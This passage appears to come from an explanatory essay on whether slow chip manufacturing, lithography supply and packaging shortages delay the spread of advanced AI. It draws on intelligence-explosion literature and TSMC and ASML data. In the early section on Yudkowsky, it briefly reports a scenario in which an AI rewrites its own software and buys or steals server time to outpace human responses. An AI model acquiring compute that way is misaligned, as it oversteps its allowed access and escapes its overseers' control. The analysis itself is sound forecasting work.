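# Do physical bottlenecks slow the spread of advanced AI compared with change in software alone?

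## What is the argument about physical bottlenecks, and what does it depend on?

In the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), physical bottlenecks are the slow steps in making, housing and powering the machines that run AI. An AI model is a large file of numbers that its owner can copy within hours to every data centre with suitable chips, but a new fab, a factory that makes computer chips, takes years to build. Some people conclude that advanced AI will spread through the world more slowly than its software improves, and that rival states, governments and other opponents will have time to react. Others agree that building fabs takes much longer than copying models, but reject this conclusion.

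In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same contrast to explain why software deserves attention first. A developer can put an improved AI system back to work on AI research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years to manufacture and build facilities for. They find the slow pace of hardware only partly reassuring, because software, the fastest part of the process, may be able to improve without more hardware.

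### From quartz to a working data centre

Compute, the computing capacity available to train, test or run AI systems, is produced by a long chain of industries. Mines supply quartz, copper and other raw materials. Refiners turn the quartz into very pure silicon, which specialist firms grow into crystals and slice into wafers. Fabs build circuits on the wafers layer by layer. For the most advanced processor chips, known as leading-edge logic, they print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Memory manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one AI chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates leading-edge manufacturing, calls its version CoWoS. Server makers mount the chips in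 racks with networking and cooling equipment. Builders put up the data centre that holds the racks, and a grid connection or on-site generators supply the power. A company can load and use a model on the chips only after all these steps are complete.

Each link has its own lead time, the time from deciding to build or buy something to having it in use. *Counting Atoms*, an unsigned website about the AI supply chain, gives 12–18 months for a data-centre building and 18–36 months for its electrical infrastructure. These figures are only indicative, but they illustrate that the most visible part of a project may not be the part that delays it. Lead times do not simply add together, because a company can order transformers while a fab is still making its chips. The completion date therefore depends on whichever chain of orders finishes last.

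### Where the debate came from

The worry about speed goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He treated hardware mainly as an expense. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron, and he thought it fairly probable that twice the cost of a machine with ordinary human abilities would be enough to build an ultraintelligent one. He remarked in passing that a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

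Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later considered how long the new equipment would take to build, using a nuclear chain reaction as an analogy. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 further neutrons. About 0.6% of these were delayed because they came from the decay of fission products. The reaction would have died out without them, so its intensity doubled only every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky allowed that building new sensors and manipulators might act like the delayed neutrons. An AI that needed new physical tools to improve further would then improve only as fast as those tools could be built, however quickly it thought.

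Yudkowsky doubted that physical bottlenecks would hold an AI back for long. In his scenario, the AI first rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on existing servers, neither of which requires a new chip factory. He considered such factories so slow an investment that an AI would turn to them only after exhausting its other options. By then, he suggested, it might be able to predict the structure of proteins, order custom proteins from commercial laboratories and use them to make molecular factories. The forecast of molecular factories now looks weaker, because Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020 and no such factories have followed. However, AlphaFold is a specialised program, and Yudkowsky had a far more general intelligence in mind.

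*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) sorts the sources of hardware by timescale. In the short term, a project can buy computers or rent them through the cloud. As digital minds take up more of the world's computing capacity, the price of the rest rises. New factories and better chips normally take several years, although Bostrom expected superintelligence to shorten that lag radically. He also described a possible "hardware overhang," in which human-level software first appears when there is already enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. But he cautioned that the first human-level system might come from a large project already using expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply.

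### Three feedback loops

These earlier writers mostly treated self-improvement as one process with several inputs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, divides it into three loops with different delays. In each loop, better AI helps produce still better AI.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main time lag | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
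|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new leading model; much less for improvements to an existing one | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring new technology into fabs, then many months to print a stock of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories, including their supplies | Years to build new fabs | About 80% |

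Forethought considers the slowest loop the most likely to accelerate once AI runs it, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, and better designs add to that, whereas research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict, but they illustrate that a loop can have a long lag and still be likely to accelerate.

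Lags also vary within each loop. A fab can often print a new chip design without delay, while an improved lithography machine must be built and installed before it can print chips. If AI takes over the quick steps first, the first gains in hardware would come from better designs made in existing fabs.

### The five premises

The claim that physical bottlenecks give the rest of the world time to respond rests on five premises:

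1. The effect that people fear or hope for needs new hardware.
2. That hardware takes a long time to build.
3. Outsiders can see the building going on.
4. Opponents can act before the builders finish.
5. The action they take works.

The claim that bottlenecks slow the spread of AI depends only on the two premises about hardware and building time. The other three are needed to conclude that this slowness creates an opportunity. The full argument is more likely to fail because it needs all five. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the full argument about a one in three chance.

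Some effects of advanced AI depend on new hardware much more than others. An army of robots needs factories, but a cyberattack or a large jump in the quality of AI research may need only chips that are already running. Chan and colleagues add a case in which physical bottlenecks can favour the attacker by slowing the defence more than the threat. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people must manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time.

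A fab or a large data centre is hard to hide, but seeing the building reveals little about the work inside. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their AI research without outsiders noticing, since they use their newest systems internally first. Opponents might watch the construction closely and still misjudge when the facilities began to matter.

The length of the delay determines what kind of action is possible. Bostrom distinguished three speeds for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Over decades, states could negotiate treaties and try out new institutions. Over months or years, they could apply existing institutions and security systems but would lack the time to develop new ones. Over minutes, hours or days, people could do little beyond carrying out plans made in advance. A two-year wait for a fab is therefore much more useful to a government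 with export controls already in force than to one that has yet to draft them.

### Three replies

One reply is that the delays are shorter than they look, because lead times run from the decision to build, and companies have already made many of those decisions. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of US national income, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A laboratory that makes a breakthrough next year would draw on data centres and fabs whose construction began well before it. Opponents would have only the time left on those projects in which to act, which may be a few months even where the full lead time is several years. But builders can prepare only for demand that they or their investors foresee. If a breakthrough called for a hundred times the planned number of chips, most of the orders would face the full lead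 time.

Another reply is that AI will shorten the delays. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, tracking their actions in real time and adjusting plans for complicated projects. This stage needs only smarter AI, so it could come before capable robots. Fully autonomous robot factories would follow when human labour reached its limits. Together, these stages could lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical output would grow very fast once machines could build and run the factories that make more machines.

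Sceptics answer that much of the delay comes from physical processes rather than thinking. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that growth rates in chip manufacturing might rise by only 20–30% over two to three years, even with humanoid robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Concrete takes time to cure, and new equipment needs test runs. A chip factory also has to put real wafers through thousands of steps to find out what goes wrong, and even a perfect analyst would have to wait for that data.

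People disagree about how far this objection applies. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could maintain and expand their own mines, fabs, power plants and robots without human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Much of their disagreement comes from different views of what robots lack. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies, in which case smarter AI would remove most of the obstacle. Lee points to hands, durability and repair costs, and to the unwritten knowledge of the thousands of people in Taiwan who keep particular machines working. However, AI could cut months from a construction schedule long before it could do without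 human labour entirely.

The remaining reply is that the AI chips already made and running are enough. This depends on the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates with no increase in hardware. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this happens if doubling the research effort on algorithms at least doubles their quality while the number of chips stays constant. The same chips can then support twice as much digital research, which doubles the quality again, and progress continues until it meets some other limit.

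A participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* objected to Bostrom's idea of an overhang, arguing that developers would probably have used up any spare hardware on the way to human-level AI, and that an overhang is in any case a one-off gain. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* likewise argues that any promising AI would already be running near the peak of the hardware available. The critics were right that leading developers would not leave cheap computing power idle while they worked on clever software. But developers can reassign chips that are already in use. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do research at expert level, at running costs like today's, the compute of a single frontier developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The overhang that matters now comes from switching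 chips from one use to another, which means giving up whatever they were doing before.

### Delay, growth rate and ceiling

"Bottleneck" can mean a delay in arrival, a lower rate of growth or a ceiling on what is possible. Each calls for different evidence.

Construction records and delivery times are good evidence of a delay, but they do not show that growth will be slow. If every fab takes three years to build and companies double their orders each year, output also doubles each year, three years behind the orders. The same caution applies to the estimate of 20–30% for chip manufacturing. The essay cites lead times of 12–18 months for lithography machines, which delay each delivery. Whether they also restrain growth depends on how fast ASML and its suppliers can increase annual production.

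Delay and growth interact when output feeds back into production. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, analyses this interaction through the "generation time", the time one round of the feedback loop takes. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds fits into any finite period, so capability cannot grow to infinity by a fixed date, no matter how much each round adds.

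Growth can still become extremely fast when each generation takes a fixed time, such as two years. Suppose each round adds the square of the current capability, so that *A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *A*ₙ², where *A*ₙ is capability after *n* rounds. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. It only doubles in the first two years but grows more than 1,800-fold in eight, so judging the danger by the first round would be badly misleading.

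Growth is even more explosive when a feedback loop shortens its own delay. Ord recounts a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings finishes in four years. In practice, factories can produce a new generation of chips only so quickly. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, this kind of explosive growth stops.

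A ceiling is a level that progress cannot pass, however long it continues. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate ceilings for the three loops in terms of effective compute, which adjusts compute for software efficiency, so that an algorithm needing half the computation counts as a doubling. They estimate that software could improve by about 13 more factors of ten, though the range is wide. Chip technology could improve by about two factors of ten within the current way of making chips, and by about six in total near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. For chip production, they estimate that AI's share of world electricity could rise a hundredfold from its level in early 2025 and that solar power on Earth could multiply total energy supply by about 3,000,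 which together give a factor of 300,000, or about eighteen doublings. These estimates are admittedly rough, but even if the energy figure is a thousand times too high, it leaves room for about eight doublings. Limits that far away will not give opponents any extra time in the next few years.

Research done with a fixed stock of chips may reach a limit sooner. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, here research labour, can replace another, here compute. If it is above one, a software intelligence explosion looks at least possible. If it is below one, adding digital researchers without adding chips eventually contributes almost nothing, and an explosion would require returns to research so strong that a constant human workforce could have started one on its own.

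Where that ceiling lies determines when, and how much, the physical delays slow progress. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, so further progress has to wait for new chips and fabs. In its "rapid" scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before they cause a noticeable pause.

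## How long does it take to make more AI chips, and could AI shorten it?

How long it takes to make more chips depends on how much the chipmaker has to create from scratch. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing process, build capacity for it and reach high-volume production. A new fab for an existing process takes less time. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that construction takes two to three years, and raising production from the first wafers to full output takes another one to two. TSMC can also get more chips out of its existing buildings. For example, it is converting tools from its 5 nm lines to make 3 nm chips.

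TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm because of demand for AI chips. In April 2026, it expected new fabs to start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half and in Japan in 2028. The first two dates are much sooner than Wei's three to five years because TSMC already had projects under way and had finished the Arizona building. A surge in demand can therefore bring some new capacity within a year or two, but only where a chipmaker started building before the surge.

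Wei kept repeating that there are "no shortcuts," partly in answer to questions about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to manufacture chips. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* raises the possibility that the message is psychological warfare, and TSMC does gain if potential rivals expect a long, difficult wait. But independent records give similar figures. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, examined about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting time for permits and preparation.

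### From an order to a finished chip

An engineer who builds AI tools for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates that AGI would raise growth rates in chip manufacturing by only 20–30%. Chipmakers have to order lithography machines early. The engineer says an EUV machine has a lead time of 12–18 months, including four or five months for assembly, or seven to nine for assembly and installation in the fab. Shipping one machine takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

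While the machines are on order, the company can design the building, apply for permits and start construction. Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte, described the size of the job in a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest. A large fab may have 40,000 square metres of clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. The room holds about 2,000 tools, which average 50 connections each to power, gases, water and other services. Construction takes 30–40 million hours of work.

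Engineers then install the tools and adjust them until the whole line works. This can take a long time. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by April 2026, at least fourteen months before volume production was due to begin. New types of machine add further delays. ASML's latest High-NA EUV machine, which prints finer patterns than the standard model, processed 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests. However, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, it still spends more time out of service than mature equipment.

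Engineers then have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. They run trial wafers, find out why chips fail, change the settings and try again. The Samsung engineer estimates that this has taken one to two years for the most advanced processes. The fab can sell the working chips in the meantime, so low yield reduces output but doesn't stop it.

A wafer can take months to go from bare silicon to finished circuits, even on a well-tuned production line. Packaging and testing usually add some weeks once a packaging line is free, but Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited its customers' growth.

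| Step | Approximate time now | Overlap with other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Order and receive an EUV machine | 12–18 months | Can run alongside design and construction |
| Design, permits and construction | 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States | Design can continue after construction starts |
| Install and tune the tools | 3–4 months for one EUV machine, longer for a whole fab | Needs a clean building, but can go area by area |
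| Raise the yield | 1–2 years for a leading-edge process | The fab sells working chips meanwhile |
| Process a wafer | Months | Thousands of wafers move through the line together |
| Package and test | Weeks, if a line is free | Needs finished wafers |

TechPowerUp dates the start of the project to build TSMC's first 2 nm fab in the Taiwanese city of Kaohsiung to August 2022. TSMC began high-volume 2 nm production a little over three years later, in the fourth quarter of 2025. A typical Taiwanese fab building takes 13 months to construct, but TSMC was still developing the 2 nm process during those years, so faster construction might not have produced chips any sooner.

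### Why an American fab takes twice as long as a Taiwanese one

Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives Exyte's breakdown of construction times by region. VerWey's averages cover a longer period and run from the start of construction to the start of production. Exyte's times instead start with design and permits, and its *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* says the Taiwanese figure ends with handover of the building.

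| Region | Exyte: months before construction | Exyte: months of construction | Exyte: total | VerWey: months from construction start to production, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 21 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 | 26 (all of Southeast Asia) |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | 23 (with the Middle East) |
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 | 24 (all of the Americas) |
| China | – | – | – | 23 |
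| South Korea | – | – | – | 20 |
| Japan | – | – | – | 19 |

Slow permits explain less of the American delay than people often think. Exyte's American projects start construction eight months later than its Taiwanese ones, then take eleven months longer to build. Tom's Hardware attributes the gap to Taiwan's simpler permit process and to round-the-clock construction, which is not the practice in the United States or Europe. Blaschitz put more weight on experience. He said that Taiwanese drawings contain half the detail of Western ones because the crews build fabs every day and don't need the rest.

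VerWey's figures also suggest that countries build fabs faster with practice. In the United States, the number of new projects fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while the average build time rose from 665 days to 918. China went from 14 projects in the 1990s to 95 in the 2010s, and its average build time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. These trends do not prove that practice caused the speed, because a country that builds fabs quickly will also attract more of them. Large size does not seem to prevent fast construction, since China's largest fabs took an average of only 655 days.

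Experience is the part of Taiwan's advantage that AI seems most likely to help others copy. An AI system could check drawings for clashes between pipes, re-plan the work after a late delivery and guide a new crew through an unfamiliar task. It could also draft permit applications, but officials would still have to decide how much environmental risk to accept. A better schedule would not remove a city's objections to construction at night either.

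TSMC may learn from its own projects too. Its first Arizona fab began commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. By January 2026, the company had started building a third there and was applying for a permit for a fourth. Wei said in April that the experience had made TSMC much more confident about its progress in Arizona than a year earlier.

### The Samsung engineer's estimate

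The engineer imagines that AGI arrives tomorrow and can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, projects that capacity for chips at 7 nm and below will grow by 14% a year. The engineer expects AGI to raise that to 16.8–18.2% a year over the next two to three years. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% to 8.4–9.1%.

These are small changes. At 14% a year, capacity would be 48% larger after three years. With the engineer's AGI it would be 59–65% larger, which is 8–11% more capacity than without it.

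The first reason for this pessimism is that the supply of machines is slow to expand. ASML's suppliers have to expand their specialised production, and grinding optics, assembling machines and testing them all take time. The essay gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines per quarter in one place and per year in another. The annual figure is correct, because ASML (2026) gives its capacity for 2026 as around 65 standard EUV machines. The essay also cites a rule of thumb from the research group Epoch AI that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

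Another reason is that changes have to be tested on real wafers. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when the fab runs a thousand wafers a day. No model of all these interactions is accurate enough to replace the trials, and sensors may miss the relevant signal.

The engineer estimates that concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength and that new equipment has to run for weeks or months before certain faults appear. Despite these delays, AGI might save three to six months on an 18–38 month construction project through better scheduling and coordination.

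The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little. Advanced fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal to a $300 million machine could cause enormous losses. Even robots that never made such mistakes might raise production by less than 1%. Technicians are in short supply, but entry-level training takes only 8–10 weeks and full qualification about two years, so companies could train people faster than they could build millions of robots.

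The engineer is 70–80% confident in this account of the bottlenecks but calls the 20–30% figure a guess, noting that companies keep secret much of the information needed for a better estimate. The engineer would take AGI's effect more seriously if it helped ASML increase production from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Other evidence that would count includes simulations that accurately predict yield, strong concrete that sets in hours, a new way to print chips without EUV, or cases where automation removed the need for physical trials in another complex industry.

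### Faster projects and faster growth

The essay is more convincing about the individual steps than about how they add up to a growth rate. If every fab opened six months earlier in an industry whose capacity grows 14% a year, capacity at any given date would be about 7% higher, but the growth rate would eventually return to 14%. The same six months would add more in a faster-growing industry, about 22% if capacity were growing at 50% a year.

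Shorter projects can also raise the growth rate itself, because crews, cranes and engineers can move on to the next fab sooner. A crew that finishes each building in half the time can put up twice as many in a decade. The essay does not include this effect, which would be large only if crews were the limiting factor. It would do little for a chipmaker still waiting for lithography machines.

We can test the 14% baseline against ASML's plans. The company plans to make 30% more standard EUV machines in 2027 than in 2026, and by July it was looking into another 30% increase for 2028. That would mean roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October it was looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figure, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

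Suppose lithography machines limit capacity, and first-year deliveries add 14 units to an existing stock of 100. If deliveries then rise by 30% a year, they add about 18 units in the second year and 24 in the third, so capacity grows by 14%, then 16%, then almost 18%. Ordinary demand would then have produced the whole increase that the engineer expects from AGI.

The calculation is rough. Advanced processes use EUV for more steps, so 30% more machines may not mean 30% more wafers, and SEMI may already have counted some of ASML's expansion. But it shows that 14% is a poor guide to how fast the industry can expand. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has said the company expects to ship about 65 machines in 2026, over 50% more than the year before.

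TSMC's newest processes are expanding much faster than 14% a year. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* reports planned growth of 70% a year through 2028 for TSMC's 2 nm process and A16, a later process in the same family. High percentages are normal for a new process, which starts from almost nothing, and some of the new capacity replaces older lines. But the newest processes matter more for AI than their share of wafers suggests, because they can fit more computing power on each chip.

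On the other hand, ASML's situation supports the engineer's view that money cannot quickly remove the limit. ASML made a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and some customers have asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. Despite this strong incentive to make more machines, it still expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. To go from 65 machines to 200 in two years, ASML would have to increase production by 75% a year. AGI would need to more than double the planned rate of expansion, and ASML's suppliers would have to do much of the work.

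TSMC sounded less worried. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it works with toolmakers well in advance. Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* quotes an analyst who expects ASML to make 88 EUV machines in 2027 and TSMC to get 38 of them, when it would like about 45. If that is right, even the largest buyer will receive about 16% fewer machines than it wants.

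### What is physics and what is waiting

Only part of today's lead time comes from processes that nobody knows how to speed up. Assembling an EUV machine takes four or five months, but customers wait 12–18 months for one. The other seven to fourteen months are spent obtaining parts and waiting in the queue. Some parts, especially the optics, are slow to make, but the queue also results from past decisions about how much capacity to build.

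If a chipmaker already had its permits, its machines in storage and a process that worked well, it could produce its first wafers about 20 months after starting construction at Taiwan's pace. Construction would take about 13 months and installing the EUV machines three or four more, and this estimate assumes another three months for the first wafers. An American project needs 38 months before it can start production. The 20-month estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the time needed to get thousands of other tools working properly, but the comparison suggests that American projects could avoid a large part of their lead time with methods that builders already use.

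The engineer's estimate that AI could shorten construction by three to six months therefore looks low for the United States. An American builder who matched Taiwan's schedule would save 19 months without any new technology. AI might not save all of that time, since some of it depends on permits and night work. AI could save much less in Taiwan, where crews already work quickly.

AI could also shorten the yield phase by reducing the number of trial rounds, even if each wafer takes just as long to process. If a run takes three months and engineers need six rounds in sequence, the trials take eighteen months. An AI system that chose experiments well enough to need only three rounds would cut this to nine months. Engineers would still have to run wafers, but fabs already test many settings in parallel and inspect wafers partway through, so the number of rounds is not fixed. It depends partly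 on how much engineers or an AI system can learn from each round.

Caution about investing causes a further delay. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, and TSMC has to commit the money years before it knows how many chips its customers will buy. If they buy too few, it could be left with empty fabs. Wei joked in July that every customer tells him the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC therefore builds less than its customers request, and it checks the progress of their data centres to make sure that its chips will not sit in storage.

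AGI could change that calculation even if it didn't speed up construction. In 2026 TSMC raised its annual capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, compared with a total of $101 billion over the previous three years. It raised the budget because customers expected AI to earn money. If AI could do most office work, those expectations would presumably rise much further, and customers might pay for fabs in advance or agree to cover the losses if demand fell. The engineer's estimate leaves out this response. The extra investment would have little effect in the first two years, because ASML has already committed most of its machines for that period, but the effect would grow after that.

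### More computing from the fabs that exist

The quickest gains come from fabs already running. ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers. Its sales of service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third, and Evertiq reports strong demand for the upgrades in particular. TSMC is shifting capacity between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines, and plans to close two old fabs and use the space to support leading-edge production.

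Longer working hours would add almost nothing inside the fabs, which already run day and night all year. Round-the-clock work could help at construction sites and at the ASML suppliers that still close overnight, if they can find the staff.

Raising yield, the share of chips that work, immediately increases the output from every wafer. If a line raised its yield from 70% to 90%, it would make 29% more working chips with the same machines. But this gain is available only once, and some of TSMC's yields are already high. TSMC reported in July that a memory test circuit for its next process, A14, had a yield of almost 90%, two years before volume production. Raising that to 100% would produce only about 11% more working circuits. Large AI processors are harder to make without defects than small test circuits, so they probably have more room for improvement.

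Small design changes can also help. TSMC plans a version of A14, called A13, that shrinks the pattern to 97% of its original width and height. This saves about 6% of the chip's area, so slightly more chips fit on each wafer. Customers can also carry over their designs easily. By comparison, the full step from 2 nm to A14 makes chips 10–15% faster at the same power and fits about 20% more circuits in the same area.

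Better processor designs could matter much more. The engineer deliberately considered only the number of chips that fabs can make, but AI developers care about how much computing they get. A new design that did twice as much useful work per wafer would double the computing power of a fab's output, while AGI in the engineer's scenario adds only 8–11% to capacity after three years. The new chips would still need months to pass through the fab, plus time for testing, corrections and installation in data centres, but they would not have to wait for a new building or more lithography machines.

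The evidence that AI has improved chip design is modest so far. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Engineers checked the change and adopted it for an upcoming generation. However, standard design software would have found the same saving at a later stage, so the result suggests that AI can contribute to chip design but is weaker evidence that it has made chips much better.

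In manufacturing, AI tools already help to analyse defects, which is the Samsung engineer's job, so the baseline growth rate includes some of AI's contribution. ASML has also formed a partnership with the French company Mistral AI. TipRanks' *ASML reports Q3 EPS EUR 5.49 vs. EUR 5.28 last year* says ASML aims to make its machines more productive and improve its customers' yields, but this is a goal rather than a measured gain. Exyte has used a digital model to test the design of a very large German fab before construction. It reports that the method pays for itself in less than six months through savings in energy and operating costs, but does not say how much sooner the fab will open.

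## Which shortages have limited AI chip supply since 2023, and how fast did they ease?

AI chip production since 2023 has run into shortages of advanced packaging, then high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and increasingly leading-edge logic, but output still grew very fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an October 2026 estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months.

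Growth was even faster in 2023, at about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly H100 sales rose from about 57,000 to 422,000 that year.

### How Epoch AI estimates the shortages

TSMC and the memory makers do not publish how much of their output goes into AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates it by comparing the components AI chips needed with the total supply. Its figures cover the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) for each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

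Epoch uses company accounts and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips were sold, adds chips and parts still in stock, and then works out what each chip required. It calculates the number of packaging wafers by dividing the number of chips by the number that fit on a wafer and by the share that survive packaging. For example, if 15 chips fit on a wafer and 95% survive, a million chips need about 70,000 wafers. Epoch assumes that packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so it assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory to the previous quarter.

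Epoch estimates total supply differently for each component. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm and 5 nm processes by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 at 3 nm, and adjusts for TSMC's roughly 90% share of world production. For CoWoS, it takes analysts' estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. It measures HBM in dollars, using the memory makers' revenue and estimated market shares.

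| Component | Supply in 2024 | Supply in 2025 | Growth | Four designers' share in 2024 | Four designers' share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | About 350,000 wafers | About 640,000 wafers | About 85% | 98% in the last quarter | 87% (84% in the last quarter) |
| HBM | $18 billion | $35 billion | About 95% | 66% | 90% (97% in the last quarter) |
| Logic at 3–5 nm | About 2.5 million wafers | About 3.8 million wafers | About 50% | 7% | 10% |

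Epoch estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000. They differ more on Google's use in 2025, which Epoch puts at 81,000 and JP Morgan at 96,000. Epoch's annual figures are more reliable than its quarterly ones, because a timing error of a few weeks moves components from one quarter into the next. Its logic figures also assume a fixed price per wafer, so they would be too high if TSMC raised its prices.

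### Packaging eased within months, but not for good

Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. The four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83% in the second quarter and was 84–86% for the rest of the year.

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC expanded quickly. Its CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Analysts expect 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports industry talk of another doubling after that. Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive after being ordered, compared with 12–18 months for an EUV machine, which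 helps explain why TSMC could add packaging capacity faster than logic capacity.

Epoch AI's two estimates of the four designers' share of packaging in 2025 seem to conflict because they cover different periods. The March 2026 estimate of over 90% covers a full year starting about eight weeks early, in November 2024, to match when chips sold in 2025 were packaged. It therefore includes more of the tightest period than calendar 2025 does, and leaves out the last weeks of 2025, when TSMC had the most capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), published in May, puts the share at roughly 80–85%, but only for the months after the shortage eased.

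The choice of dates is enough to explain the gap. The four designers used roughly 560,000 packaging wafers in 2025, or 87% of the about 640,000 that TSMC could supply that calendar year. TSMC could supply only 580,000–625,000 in the earlier twelve months, and the same 560,000 wafers would be 90–97% of that. Epoch also changed how it counts unfinished chips, so the comparison is not exact. Its estimates of the logic share in 2025 range from 10% to 12% for similar reasons.

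In mid-2025, the spare capacity was mostly in an older form of CoWoS, while the version Nvidia needed for its Blackwell chips stayed tight. In July 2026, Wei acknowledged that packaging was limiting TSMC's customers again. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that it was still short in September. A fivefold expansion of capacity had ended the worst of the shortage for about a year before demand caught up.

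### Memory has been short since 2025

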